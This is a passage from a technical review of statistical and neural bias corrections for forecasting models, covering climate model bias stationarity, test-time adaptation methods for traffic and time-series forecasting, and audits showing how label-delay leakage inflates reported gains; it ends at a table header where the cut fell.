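One indirect test is a pseudo-reality study, which treats one climate model as the truth and corrects the others towards it, so that researchers know the "true" future and can check whether a correction fitted on the present still works. *Nonstationarities of Regional Climate Model Biases in European Seasonal Mean Temperature and Precipitation Sums* (Maraun, 2012) applies this test to a set of regional models for Europe. Biases were relatively stable in general, and correction improved the projections on average. However, winter temperature biases changed in the Alps and over ice-covered seas, because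 models differ in how strongly the loss of snow and ice affects the absorption of sunlight. Summer temperature biases changed where models responded differently in cloud cover and soil moisture.

*Striking Stationarity of Large-Scale Climate Model Bias Patterns under Strong Climate Change* (Krinner and Flanner, 2018) found even stronger evidence that bias patterns are stable. It compared each model's map of biases in a preindustrial climate with the maps of many models after a quadrupling of carbon dioxide. In almost all cases, the most highly correlated map came from the same model. The result was similar for two historical periods.

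An old correction can be the wrong size even when the pattern of the bias is stable. Suppose a model is 2 °C too warm in half the world and 2 °C too cold in the other half, and both biases double as the climate warms. The old and new bias maps have a correlation of 1, but the old correction removes only half of the new bias. Pseudo-reality studies also cannot detect errors that all the models share, because these errors do not appear as differences between models.

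*Is Bias Correction of Regional Climate Model (RCM) Simulations Possible for Non-Stationary Conditions?* (Teutschbein and Seibert, 2013) used real observations in a split-sample test of corrections to temperature and precipitation from 15 regional models for five Swedish river catchments. It fitted the corrections on cold years and tested them on warm ones, and did the same with dry and wet years. Simple methods, such as changing all values by a fixed amount or factor, left large errors. Distribution mapping did better. It corrects each value according to its rank, so cold days and hot days can get different corrections.

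A bias can seem to change over time but actually depend on the weather. Suppose a model is 2 °C too cold on cold days and correct on hot days. If half the days are cold, the average bias is −1 °C, and a fixed correction adds 1 °C. In a warmer period with 20% cold days, the average bias is −0.4 °C, so the fixed correction makes the results 0.6 °C too warm on average. A correction that adds 2 °C only on cold days is still right. The change in the share of cold days is a covariate shift, which a suitable correction fitted once can handle.

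Applying different corrections to different values does not always remove the bias in a later period. *Impact of Bias Nonstationarity on the Performance of Uni- and Multivariate Bias-Adjusting Methods* (Van de Velde, Demuzere and colleagues, 2022) tested six methods for correcting precipitation, evaporation and temperature at Uccle in Belgium. The methods were fitted on 1970 to 1989 and tested on 1998 to 2017. All six left larger biases in the later period, most clearly in winter and summer precipitation, and the biased rainfall led to biased estimates of river flow. Part of the change may be chance, because rainfall at a single place can differ considerably from one 20-year period to another even in a stable climate. Krinner and Flanner studied large-scale patterns, where much of this local variation averages out, so their result and the one from Uccle can both be correct.

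## Corrections updated during deployment

A correction fitted once becomes outdated when the forecaster's errors change, but those errors can still be measured during deployment. If the forecaster predicts the next hour's traffic, road sensors will have measured that traffic an hour later. A small correction can therefore keep learning from true labels while the backbone stays frozen.

### Labels that arrive on their own

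Most research on test-time adaptation comes from image recognition, where the images a deployed system receives have no labels. TENT, a well-known method, works without labels by adjusting a classifier to make its predictions more confident. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Battling the Non-stationarity in Time Series Forecasting via Test-time Adaptation* that this does not apply to forecasting, because a forecast of 120 vehicles has no class probabilities to sharpen. *Learning with Calibration* tested TENT on METR-LA and reported an MAE of 4.84, compared with 3.46 for ST-TTC, the paper's own method, which learns from the measured values.

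The label for a multi-step forecast arrives one step at a time. With readings every five minutes, a 12-step forecast issued at 8:00 covers 8:05 to 9:00, so half of its label is known by 8:30 and the label is complete, or matured, by 9:00. Updating a correction on the matured label uses the errors at every step of the horizon, but they come from a forecast made an hour earlier. Updating on the part already observed is faster but leaves out the errors at later steps. The choice matters more at long horizons, since the label of a 720-step hourly forecast takes 30 days to mature.

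### Adjusting the frequencies of a forecast

ST-TTC waits for matured labels. It places a small calibrator after the frozen backbone and repeats these steps each time a new reading arrives:

1. The backbone makes its forecast. For each node, a Fourier transform splits the H predicted values into their average and a set of waves with different frequencies. Each wave has an amplitude A (its height) and a phase P (its position in time).
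2. The calibrator sorts the frequencies into four groups. Every node has two trainable numbers per group, a and φ, which change the amplitude to A(1 + a) and the phase to P + φ.
3. An inverse transform turns the result back into a forecast, which ST-TTC issues.
4. The new sample joins a queue that holds as many samples as the horizon has steps. The oldest sample leaves the queue once its label has matured.
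5. The calibrator corrects the backbone's forecast for that old sample, compares the result with the label, and takes one gradient step to improve a and φ. The next forecast uses the updated numbers.

Suppose a four-step forecast is 100, 120, 100, 80, which is an average of 100 plus one wave with an amplitude of 20. Setting a to 0.5 for the wave gives 100, 130, 100, 70. Setting a to 0.1 for the average instead gives 110, 130, 110, 90. Adding a quarter of a cycle to the wave's phase gives 120, 100, 80, 100, so the peak comes one step earlier. All adjustments start at zero, so the first forecasts are unchanged.

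*Learning with Calibration* motivates this design with daily cycles, such as a rush hour that grows or starts later, but an hour-long forecast is too short to contain a daily wave. With 12 five-minute steps, the first group holds the average, the second a 60-minute wave, the third a 30-minute wave, and the fourth all faster waves. A late rush hour appears in such a forecast mainly as a wrong level and slope. Changing the phase cannot delay the rush hour, because any part of a wave that moves past the end of the hour reappears at the beginning.

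The published code also applies the calibrator to standardised values, so the adjustment scales a forecast's distance from the training average. If that average is 100 vehicles and *a* is 0.1 for the first group, a forecast averaging 140 rises to 144, but one averaging 60 falls to 56. To correct forecasts for a sensor that now counts ten more vehicles at all hours, *a* would have to be positive by day and negative at night.

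The calibrator is small and changes slowly, which limits how much it can worsen a forecast. It has eight parameters per node, or 5,728 for the 716 San Diego sensors. The optimiser moves each parameter by roughly 0.0001 per update, so an amplitude can change by about 3% in a day of 288 updates. The calibrator can therefore follow a change of season but not a traffic accident. If all amplitudes stay within 5% of their original values and all phases within 0.05 radians, the corrected forecast differs from the original by at most about 7% of the original's size.

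### Small gains on standard tests, larger ones under shift

The improvements are small on ordinary benchmarks. *Learning with Calibration* tested ST-TTC with six backbones on standard traffic, air-quality and electric-vehicle charging data. ST-TTC reduced the RMSE by 0.2% to 2.0% in each of 30 combinations of backbone and dataset. The gain on the air-quality dataset KnowAir was never above 0.3%.

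The next table gives the MAE in more difficult settings, averaged over the 12 forecast steps. PatchSTG is a transformer built for large networks.

| Data | Backbone | Without ST-TTC | With ST-TTC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LargeST-SD | PatchSTG | 16.90 | 16.72 | −1.1% |
| LargeST-GBA | PatchSTG | 19.50 | 19.16 | −1.7% |
| PEMS08, a tenth of the training data | STID | 24.03 | 23.75 | −1.2% |
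| KnowAir, a tenth of the training data | STID | 22.58 | 21.72 | −3.8% |
| Shifted San Diego split, 10% new nodes | STONE | 30.18 | 28.29 | −6.3% |
| Shifted San Diego split, 15% new nodes | STONE | 28.45 | 26.59 | −6.5% |
| Shifted San Diego split, 20% new nodes | STONE | 28.86 | 26.67 | −7.6% |

With a tenth of the training data, about half of the improvements were above 2%. The gains were largest on KnowAir. This may be because a tenth of its training data covers only about January to March 2015, while the test runs from March to December 2018, so the backbone was trained without any summer data. The correction recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost by training on less data. It reduced STGCN's MAE from 20.59 to 20.09, whereas STGCN trained on all the data and corrected in the same way reached 16.96.

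On the shifted San Diego split, new nodes benefited slightly more than old ones, with reductions of 6.5% to 8.0%. A new sensor needs no historical data, because its own readings train its adjustments from the second hour on. The evidence that the gain grows with the amount of shift is weaker. The average gain rises with the share of new nodes, but STONE's own error does not, and the gains at the twelfth step did not rise steadily (3.3%, 1.3% and 2.9%).

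MAPE on this split fell by 27% to 31%, much more than MAE. Since MAPE gives most weight to low true values, much of the correction probably lowered forecasts that were too high for quiet roads. This would fit a backbone that predicts too much traffic for the pandemic months.

*Learning with Calibration* also compares ST-TTC with methods that update a model continually, using the first 20% of METR-LA for training and the last 75% for testing. ST-TTC had an MAE of 3.77, compared with 4.38 for the best competitor, DOST, which updates adapters inside a modified backbone. The comparison leaves out the uncorrected Graph WaveNet backbone, so it cannot show how much of the lead comes from the correction.

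### Why wind power gained a third

The largest improvement came on the Energy-Stream wind-power data, where Chen and Liang added the correction to EAC and to STKEC, another continual-learning method.

| Stream | Backbone | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | EAC | 14.92 → 14.71 | 24.17 → 23.87 |
| Air quality | EAC | 24.15 → 23.54 | 38.22 → 37.51 |
| Wind power | EAC | 5.15 → 3.47 | 5.46 → 3.94 |
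| Traffic | STKEC | 16.25 → 16.05 | 26.73 → 26.39 |
| Air quality | STKEC | 25.44 → 24.26 | 40.11 → 39.02 |
| Wind power | STKEC | 5.41 → 3.83 | 5.72 → 4.28 |

*Learning with Calibration* attributes the gain to a drastic change in the frequencies present in the wind data. The errors themselves suggest something simpler. For any set of errors,

RMSE² = MAE² + Var(|error|).

On traffic, EAC's RMSE is 1.6 times its MAE, so many small errors are mixed with some very large ones. On wind power the ratio is only 1.06, which implies that the size of the errors has a standard deviation of about 1.8 around a mean of 5.15. This estimate is approximate because the figures are averages over four periods. Nearly all the errors were therefore about the same size, as they would be if the forecasts were almost always too high, or almost always too low, by about 5.

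After the correction, the mean size of the errors was 3.47 but their standard deviation was still about 1.9, so ST-TTC seems to have removed part of this persistent offset and little else. If each turbine's errors keep the same sign, subtracting its average recent error could reduce the RMSE to about 2, well below ST-TTC's 3.94. This baseline would be easy to test and would show whether the frequency calibrator is needed here.

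### Separate corrections for each node

*Learning with Calibration* tested variants of the method on the San Diego split with 20% new nodes. Giving all nodes the same adjustments made the forecasts worse, as one would expect if sensors are wrong in different directions, because a shared adjustment can only correct the error they have in common. Most of the benefit came from adjusting the amplitudes and little from adjusting the phases, which fits the limits of phase changes within a single hour. Correcting in the frequency domain was clearly better than applying a simple nonlinear correction to the predicted values.

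Learning from randomly chosen past samples was worse than learning from the newest matured one. This suggests that at least some of the errors changed during the test, since older samples should have been nearly as useful if the calibrator were only correcting a fixed misfit to the archive. Searching for past samples similar to the current one brought almost no further gain, and using more samples or more gradient steps per update changed the error by less than 1%.

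### Adapters for long-horizon forecasts

A separate group of methods is designed for general time series, with horizons of 96 to 720 steps. Waiting for complete labels would delay each update by the full horizon, so some of these methods also learn from incomplete labels.

TAFAS, the method from Kim, Kim and colleagues, puts one adapter before the frozen forecaster and another after it. For each variable, the input adapter changes the window x to

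x + tanh(α)(Wx + b),

where the matrix W, the offsets b and the gate α are trainable. The output adapter does the same to the forecast. W and b start at zero, so at first nothing changes.

TAFAS sets the time between updates to the length of the strongest cycle in the input window. If a window of 96 hourly readings contains four clear daily cycles, TAFAS waits 24 hours for a full cycle of new readings. It then trains both adapters on the first 24 hours of the oldest waiting forecast, together with complete labels from an earlier batch if any are available. Finally, it recalculates the waiting forecasts and replaces the parts that cover hours not yet observed. For example, on Tuesday morning it replaces the last 72 hours of a 96-hour forecast issued on Monday morning.

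*Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Medeiros, Sharifi-Noghabi and colleagues, 2025) keeps this schedule and these labels but makes the adapters smaller. Its method, PETSA, stores each large matrix as a product of two thin ones. It replaces the squared error with a three-part loss that gives outliers less weight, compares the frequencies of forecast and label, and compares their local shape.

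DynaTTA, from Grover and Etemad's *Shift-Aware Test Time Adaptation and Benchmarking for Time-Series Forecasting* (2025), estimates the current shift from recent forecast errors and drift in the model's internal representations. It uses this estimate to adjust the size of the updates and how much the adapters influence the forecast.

*COSA* (Im and Kwon, 2026) drops the input adapter because its effect inside the frozen model is hard to predict. COSA instead adds a gated linear correction to the forecast. It computes the correction from the forecast and from averages of the true values in the last ten batches, which reflect the recent level of the series.

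| Method | What it adjusts | When it updates | Labels it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-TTC | Output | At every time step | The newest matured label |
| TAFAS | Input and output | After one dominant cycle of new readings | The observed start of a recent forecast, plus matured labels |
| PETSA | Input and output | As TAFAS | As TAFAS |
| DynaTTA | Input and output | Estimated shift sets the size of updates | Values revealed after the forecast |
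| COSA | Output | After 48 forecasts, or after one dominant cycle | Complete labels |

These adapters are far larger than ST-TTC's calibrator. For a 720-step horizon, COSA has about 526,000 trainable parameters per variable, while ST-TTC's calibrator has eight per node. COSA limits the resulting estimation noise by penalizing large weights, bounding its gate and taking only three gradient steps per batch.

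### Reported gains of the adapters

Kim, Kim and colleagues report that TAFAS reduced iTransformer's average mean squared error by 5.0% at 336 steps and 5.8% at 720 steps, and DLinear's by 5.2% and 6.3%. They also compared TAFAS with updating parts of the forecaster. For iTransformer on ETTh1 at 720 steps, the frozen model had an error of 0.786. Updating the whole model raised the error to 0.832, while TAFAS reduced it to 0.704. This result supports keeping the forecaster frozen when new labels are scarce.

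The adapters' most striking result was with Chronos, a forecasting model pretrained on many other series. They cut its error on ETTm1 by 45%, from 1.385 to 0.761. But a frozen DLinear trained on ETTm1 had an error of 0.371, so the adapters were correcting a forecaster that suited the data poorly.

One of the other large gains was much smaller in later tests. For DLinear on exchange rates at 720 steps, Kim, Kim and colleagues report that error fell from 0.837 to 0.711, or 15%. Im and Kwon reran TAFAS in this setting and found a reduction of 1.3%. *DBCM* (2026), which proposes another adapter, reports 0.9%. Both later tests came from groups with a competing method to promote, but the groups are separate and their results agree closely.

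Medeiros and colleagues report that PETSA achieved the best score 127 times, against 88 for TAFAS, while using up to 33.6 times fewer parameters. The count includes ties, and the differences are often tiny. For iTransformer on ETTh1 at 720 steps, the frozen model had an error of 0.702, TAFAS 0.663 and PETSA 0.659. Counting wins also ignores their size. Across 144 settings, *DBCM* measured an average error reduction of 4.1% for TAFAS and 2.6% for PETSA. The evidence that PETSA is more accurate is therefore weak, though matching TAFAS with far fewer parameters would still be useful.

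Im and Kwon report much larger gains over frozen models for COSA, 13.9% to 17.0% on average and 26% to 32% at 720 steps. On exchange rates at 720 steps, COSA reduced DLinear's error from 0.887 to 0.349. These figures should be treated with caution, because *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes COSA as training on the targets of the same batch it corrects, and *Training on the Future* (2026) found that COSA loses accuracy on ETTm1 when labels arrive late. Im and Kwon had trouble reproducing DynaTTA's results with the released code and left DynaTTA out of their main comparison.

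*STEPS* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses no gradient updates during deployment. Once the actual values for the first steps of a forecast are known, STEPS extends the errors at those steps over the remaining steps with a curve that changes as little as possible from one step to the next. For distant steps, where the first errors are little help, it relies more on a running average of past errors at each step of the horizon and on a small network trained in advance. The reported error reduction over frozen models averages 26.8%.

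STEPS also limits the size of its corrections. On clean data, removing this limit made it slightly more accurate. When Liu and colleagues replaced some of the revealed values with extreme outliers, accuracy fell faster without the limit. Real sensors sometimes fail, so the small loss of accuracy on clean data seems worth accepting.

STEPS and TAFAS both revise forecasts that have already been issued. Comparing the revisions with the original forecasts is too easy a test, because the revisions can draw on newer readings. If a forecast for Wednesday is revised on Tuesday morning, for example, the frozen model could also make a new forecast at that point, using Monday's readings as input. The gain over this new forecast would measure what the adaptation itself adds. The revision also comes too late for anyone who had to act on Monday.

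### French electricity demand in the 2020 lockdown

Utilities used adaptive corrections long before these neural adapters existed, and the first COVID-19 lockdown tested them severely. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) studied a generalised additive model, the kind that the utility EDF relies on. It predicts demand as a sum of separate effects, such as temperature, time of year, day of the week, and demand one day and one week earlier. Each half-hour of the day has its own model, so each model gets one new label a day.

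The lockdown changed the relation between these inputs and demand. Factories and offices closed, and demand on every day began to resemble Saturday demand. The model had learned that demand jumps from Sunday to Monday, and it kept predicting that jump after it had stopped occurring. A fixed offset could not correct this, because the size of the error depended on the day of the week.

Obst and colleagues therefore froze the shape of each effect and let its multiplier change over time. With f(x_t) for the list of effects and θ_t for their multipliers, the model is

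y_t = θ_t · f(x_t) + noise, and θ_{t+1} = θ_t + a random change.

A Kalman filter estimates θ_t. After each new label, it moves the multipliers by a fraction of the forecast error, and the fraction depends on how uncertain they are. In the simplest case, with only an overall level to estimate, the fraction is

K = P/(P + σ²),

where P is the variance of the estimated level and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose demand turns out 8 gigawatts below the forecast. If P is 4 and σ² is 12, K is 0.25 and the filter lowers the level by 2. If P is 36, K is 0.75 and it lowers the level by 6. The update also reduces the uncertainty, to P(1 − K) = 9 in the second case, so the next error has less influence unless the filter assumes that the level keeps changing.

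Obst and colleagues tested a static filter, which models the multipliers as constant, and a dynamic one, which models them as drifting. They also tested a version of each that sharply raises the uncertainty on March 16, 2020, the date they give for the change in behaviour. The table gives the MAPE, with the RMSE in megawatts in brackets.

| Model | September 1 to March 15 | March 16 to April 15 | April 16 to June 7 |
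|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 1.39% (1,085) | 4.83% (2,961) | 3.12% (1,753) |
| Not adapted, plus a model of recent errors | 1.34% (1,050) | 4.28% (2,654) | 2.65% (1,464) |
| Static filter | 1.38% (1,077) | 4.81% (2,923) | 2.85% (1,588) |
| Dynamic filter | 1.26% (979) | 3.66% (2,351) | 1.89% (1,002) |
| Static filter, told the date | same as static | 2.79% (1,954) | 1.59% (855) |
| Dynamic filter, told the date | same as dynamic | 2.73% (1,902) | 1.62% (854) |

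The dynamic filter reduced the RMSE by 21% in the first month and by 43% in the second period, without any input marking the lockdown. It was also more accurate than the static filter before the lockdown, so its flexibility did not reduce accuracy in normal times. The static filter hardly helped, because years of earlier data outweighed a few weeks of new labels.

Knowing the lockdown date made a larger difference than the choice of filter. With the date, the static filter became almost as accurate as the dynamic one. A utility could have used this information at the time because the government announced the lockdown, but the dates of sensor faults and road closures are often unknown. All the models received measured temperatures instead of forecasts, so their errors in real use would have been somewhat higher.

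The unadapted model's error also fell after mid-April, from 4.83% to 3.12%, probably in part because demand had stabilised and the model's inputs, the previous day's and week's figures, now came from the lockdown as well. Comparing an adapted model's error in April with its error in June would therefore overstate the benefit of adaptation. The fair comparison is between the adapted and unadapted models in the same weeks.

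No filter could respond before the first unusual labels arrived. On March 16 and 17, the dynamic filter that was given the date had an RMSE of 2,674 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the unadapted model. A version adjusted to the change already seen in Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, had an RMSE of 1,984. But without further updates from French data, its average error from mid-April was 6.09%, almost twice that of the unadapted model, because Italian demand recovered sooner.

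## What label delay does to the reported gains

Some of the adapters described above have reported gains of 5% to 30% over a frozen model. These figures depend on when the test releases each label to the adapter. If it releases labels too early, a correction can look good because the adapter has already learned from the values it is supposed to predict.

### When a label becomes usable

Suppose a model forecasts the next four hourly readings. The table follows the label of the forecast issued at 8:00.

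| Time | Known part of the 8:00 forecast's label | Readings that a forecast issued now must predict |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | None | 9:00 to 12:00 |
| 9:00 | 9:00 | 10:00 to 13:00 |
| 10:00 | 9:00 and 10:00 | 11:00 to 14:00 |
| 12:00 | All four readings | 13:00 to 16:00 |

The label becomes available only at 12:00, so the newest complete sample at time t is from time t − H, as Li, Liu and colleagues note in *Unmix Drift* (2026).

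A test that updates the correction at 9:00 with the whole 8:00 label trains it on the readings for 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00, which are three of the four values the 9:00 forecast has to predict. Suppose the model always predicts 100, and traffic jumps from 100 to 140 at 10:00, then stays there. The 8:00 forecast has residuals of 0, 40, 40 and 40. Adding their average, 30, to the 9:00 forecast reduces its error from 40 to 10, but this correction would be impossible in real use because the last three residuals aren't known at 9:00.

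The mistake is easy to make with archived data because the archive already contains every label. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026) describes how timestamps can cause it. A label stamped with the forecast time looks available at that time, so each label also needs a record of when its window ended.

Learning from a partly observed label is not a leak, because the observed part is already known. At 10:00, for example, the readings for 9:00 and 10:00 are available. *Look Back, Correct Forward* (2026) uses new errors as they arrive to assess the forecaster's current state, but learns its corrections only from matured labels. This restriction can still greatly affect the reported gain. When Kim and colleagues applied it to PETSA's adapter, the gain on exchange rates with DLinear fell from 19.9% to 3.3%.

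### Gains that come from the leak

*Act Now* (2024) warned that online updates may make forecasts worse once the leak is removed. *Tafsut* (2026) tested updates to a pretrained forecaster on 97 forecasting tasks. The frozen model had a scaled error of 0.669. Updating it on batches of consecutive windows lowered the error to 0.568, but later windows in these batches contained the labels of earlier ones. When all windows in a batch ended at the same time, which prevented this leak, the error was 0.668, so almost all of the 15% gain came from the leak.

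In *Training on the Future*, an October 2026 audit of test-time adaptation, Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini measured how label delay affects simple corrections. They released each label either one step after the forecast, as test set-ups derived from the online forecaster FSNet do, or after the full 24-step horizon. The table gives the standardised MSE.

| Data and backbone | Correction | Frozen model | Label after 1 step | Label after 24 steps |
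|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2, DLinear | Running average of errors | 1.29 | 0.78 | 1.42 |
| ETTh2, PatchTST | Running average of errors | 6.80 | 0.63 | 1.32 |
| ETTm1, PatchTST | Fast-forgetting regression | 1.14 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| ETTm1, DLinear | Least mean squares, large steps | 1.53 | 0.25 | 2.13 |

In the first row, an apparent 39% reduction in error becomes a 10% increase under honest evaluation. The paper gives 110% as the largest difference between honest and leaky error (second row), but that is the largest among a few selected cases. In the last row, which comes from the full results, the honest error is more than eight times the leaky error.

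The leak also makes corrections that learn too fast look better than they are. On ETTm1 with PatchTST, the audit compared six versions of the same regression that differed only in how quickly they discounted old labels. The fastest performed best with the leak and worst without it, so anyone who tuned a correction on the leaky test would have chosen the wrong setting.

A longer delay can do less harm. With DLinear on ETTm1, the running average had an error of 2.64 when labels arrived after 24 steps but only 1.59 after 96. ETTm1 has a reading every 15 minutes, so 24 steps are six hours and 96 steps are a full day. Day-old errors come from a similar time of day, while six-hour-old errors come from a different part of the daily cycle.

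### Four adapters on their own models

The main part of the audit covers TAFAS, PETSA, COSA and DynaTTA. Fentazi and his co-authors ran each method's released code with its bundled PatchTST backbone and training recipe. They changed the code so that each label became available only after 24, 48 or 96 steps (H, 2H or 4H). The longer delays represent the time real systems need to collect and check measurements. Adapters that learn from partly observed labels could still do so, but those readings also arrived late.

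The models trained on the first 25% of each dataset, used the next 5% for validation and forecast the remaining 70%. To test whether a difference was more than chance, the audit took the difference in squared error at every step and resampled it 500 times in two-day blocks. Neighbouring errors are correlated, so the blocks keep them together. A difference counted as significant if its 95% interval excluded zero.

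The next table gives the standardised MSE with a label delay of H, the shortest delay that avoids using labels before they are available. The audit added the corrections in the last two rows for comparison.

| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last reading | 1.801 | 1.120 | 1.043 | 71.836 | 2.574 |
| Repeat the previous day | 0.963 | 1.484 | 1.768 | 6.456 | 0.783 |
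| Frozen PatchTST | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.755 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.403 | 1.386 | 0.656 | 4.807 | 0.412 |
| COSA | 1.024 | 1.734 | 0.648 | 5.525 | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.502 | 1.441 | 0.787 | 6.622 | 0.460 |
| DynaTTA | 0.617 | 1.488 | 0.697 | 5.456 | not run |
| Least squares bank | 0.661 | 1.508 | 0.624 | 4.758 | 0.410 |
| ELF | 0.562 | 1.065 | 0.610 | not run | not run |

All four adapters reduced the average error on ETTm1, by between 1% (PETSA) and 60% (DynaTTA). PETSA's gain was significant in only one of three training runs. However, the frozen model was so poor here that repeating the previous day's readings beat it by a wide margin, and also beat every adapter except DynaTTA.

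On the other four datasets, the largest significant gain was 0.5%, by TAFAS on Traffic, but at the two longer delays TAFAS was significantly worse than the frozen model on that dataset. PETSA was significantly worse on all four datasets even at delay H, by 5% on ETTh2, 20% on Weather, 39% on Electricity and 11% on Traffic. On Electricity, all four adapters were significantly worse than the frozen model.

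Longer delays did the most damage on ETTh2, where the data change a lot over time. At 4H, COSA's error was 55% above the frozen model's when the audit used the default settings in the code repository. With the settings from COSA's released scripts, the error on ETTh2 stayed level with the frozen model's at every delay, but the gains on ETTm1 were smaller, and the error there rose from 1.18 at H to 1.26 at 4H. With the defaults, COSA's error on ETTm1 fell from 1.02 at H to 0.90 at 2H. The extra delay had switched off COSA's updates on partly observed labels, which had apparently increased the error overall.

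How the backbone was trained mattered more than any adapter. On Electricity, PatchTST had an error of 119.6 with the audit's own training recipe and 4.76 with the recipe released with the adapters. The least squares bank reduced the poorly trained model's error by 95%, to 5.71, but the well-trained model was still more accurate without any correction.

### Corrections by recursive regression

The least squares bank consists of small regressions, one for every series and horizon step. Each computes the corrected forecast as wᵀx, where x contains four numbers: the frozen forecast, a constant 1, the latest reading and the reading from one day before the target time. The last two are measured from the mean of the past day. The weights w start at (1, 0, 0, 0), which leaves the forecast unchanged. When a label y matures, recursive least squares (RLS) updates the regression:

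g = Px / (λ + xᵀPx)

w ← w + g(y − wᵀx)

P ← (P − g xᵀP) / λ.

The matrix P represents the uncertainty in the weights, much as in the Kalman filter for French electricity demand, and g determines how far each weight moves. The forgetting factor λ controls how fast old labels lose influence. If the regression estimated only a constant, g would settle at 1 − λ. With λ = 0.99, the estimate would move 1% of the way toward each new label, giving it a memory of about 100 labels. With λ = 0.999, the memory would be about 1,000 labels, and with λ = 1, the estimate would be a plain average of all past labels.

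Because the best λ changes with the data and the delay, the bank runs six regressions with λ values from 0.99 to 1, adds the unchanged forecast as a seventh candidate, and outputs the median. On Electricity and Traffic, some regressions became unstable and reached errors in the thousands, but they did not distort the median. The median does not help when most of the regressions are slightly wrong in the same direction. On ETTh2 at 4H, the bank was 27% worse than the frozen model.

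ELF, from Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, fits a second forecaster next to the frozen one and averages the two. The second forecaster is linear. ELF applies a Fourier transform to all past input windows and labels, drops the high frequencies, and computes the weights

W = (X\*X + κI)⁻¹ X\*Y,

where X holds the transformed windows, Y the transformed labels, \* is the conjugate transpose and κ penalises large weights. To avoid inverting the full matrix every time, ELF updates the stored inverse A⁻¹ with the M newest windows, X_M:

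A⁻¹ ← A⁻¹ − A⁻¹X_M\*(I + X_M A⁻¹X_M\*)⁻¹X_M A⁻¹.

This requires inverting only an M × M matrix. The final forecast is v · (frozen forecast) + (1 − v) · (linear forecast). ELF is also a residual correction, because it adds (1 − v) · (linear forecast − frozen forecast) to the frozen forecast.

ETTm1 was the only dataset where every adapter helped, but the linear forecaster alone had an error of 0.515 there, lower than ELF's 0.562 and DynaTTA's 0.617. The linear forecaster doesn't use the frozen forecast, so the best option on ETTm1 was to replace the backbone with a linear regression.

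### Why picking the recent winner fails

An alternative to the median is to use whichever regression has been most accurate so far. With DLinear on Weather, this rule had an error of 10.52, compared with 0.80 for the median and 1.41 for the frozen model. On ETTh2, the errors were 2.75, 1.17 and 1.29, respectively.

According to the audit, the delay is the cause. Suppose forecaster A's squared error alternates daily between 1 and 100, while forecaster B's is always 10. If labels arrive a day late, a rule that picks the forecaster with the lower most recent known error chooses A on its bad days and B on A's good days. The rule's average error is 55, which is worse than always using A (50.5) or always using B (10).

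The audit's figures suggest another cause. On ETTm1, the rule had exactly the same error as the fastest regression, with both backbones and at every delay, so it must have chosen that regression almost every time. Yet that regression's forecasts were the worst of the six, and a running total of their errors would have shown this. The selection rule probably had the same leak as before, scoring each regression with its weights when the label arrived instead of the weights that produced its forecast. By then, the regression had just learned from the neighbouring reading, which makes a fast learner's error look small.

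ELF avoids a hard choice by averaging. Lee and colleagues multiply each forecaster's weight by e^(−η · loss) after every update. They compute one set of weights from the whole history and another from recent updates only, and then combine the two in the same way. The audit used a simpler rule, with weights inversely proportional to recent squared errors. If E_F is the frozen model's recent error and E_L the linear forecaster's, the frozen model gets the weight

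v = E_L / (E_F + E_L).

When the two forecasters have equal errors, each gets half the weight. If the linear forecaster's error rises to nine times the frozen model's, the frozen model gets 90%. The combined forecast therefore relies more on the frozen model when stale labels make the linear forecaster unreliable. According to the audit, this is why ELF was the only adapter that did not become harmful on ETTh2.

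That can only be part of the explanation. At 4H, the linear forecaster had an average error of 1.44 and the frozen model 1.37, which would give the frozen model a weight of just 51%. The weights must therefore have mattered mainly during short periods when the linear forecaster failed badly. Averaging itself also helps when two forecasts make different errors, and ELF's error of 1.33 was lower than that of either model.

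### DRiC and its guard

*Local and Global Recursive Ridge Regression for Online Residual Correction*, also from October 2026, is much more favourable to the adapters. It proposes a correction called DRiC and compares it with ten other methods, all of which learn only from complete labels. Forecasts cover consecutive blocks of 24 steps, and DRiC corrects each block as follows:

1. A discrete cosine transform describes the 24 forecast values as an average plus waves of increasing frequency. DRiC keeps the first eight coefficients, and does the same for the latest 24 readings.
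2. A ridge regression predicts the first eight coefficients of the residual from these 16 numbers, the latest reading and a constant.
3. DRiC turns the predicted coefficients back into 24 values, multiplies them by a blending weight α and adds them to the forecast.
4. Once the block is over, the regression learns from the actual residual.

With φ for the 18 inputs and z for the residual's eight coefficients, the last step is

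G ← ρG + φφᵀ + (1 − ρ)κI, R ← ρR + φzᵀ,

and the new regression weights are G⁻¹R. The factor ρ halves a block's influence after 128 further blocks, or about four months of hourly data.

The blending weight comes from Fujimoto and Nishi (2026), in *EPOC*, an earlier correction by the same authors. With g for the proposed corrections and e for the frozen model's residuals over the last 32 blocks,

α = Σ g·e / Σ g·g, limited to between 0 and 1.

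α is the ideal scale s* for a correction, estimated from recent data. If recent corrections mostly pointed the wrong way, α is zero and the forecast doesn't change.

A guard protects the regression from extreme values. It tracks the usual size of each series' residuals, skips any update where the residual is more than ten times that size, and limits the issued correction in the same way. The public Weather file, for example, uses −9999 to mark 81 missing values. On this file, DRiC had eight times the frozen model's error without the guard, but reduced the error by 7.9% with it. The guard skipped fewer than 1% of updates. However, it reduced DRiC's gain on Traffic with PatchTST by 2.1 percentage points.

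The least squares bank has no such guard. It raised the error by 78% on the raw Weather file but reduced it by 7.6% after the missing values were filled in. The audit used the public Weather file and doesn't mention cleaning the missing-value codes, so they may have caused some of its worst results on Weather.

DRiC has a local version, with a separate regression for each series, and a pooled version, DRiC-G, with one regression for all of them. DRiC-L8 is the local version with eight coefficients. The table gives the average reduction in MSE relative to the frozen model and covers 126 combinations of seven datasets, three backbones, three random seeds and two training periods. The Weather dataset is the version with missing values filled in.

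| Method | All | ETT | Weather | Electricity | Traffic | Memory on Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
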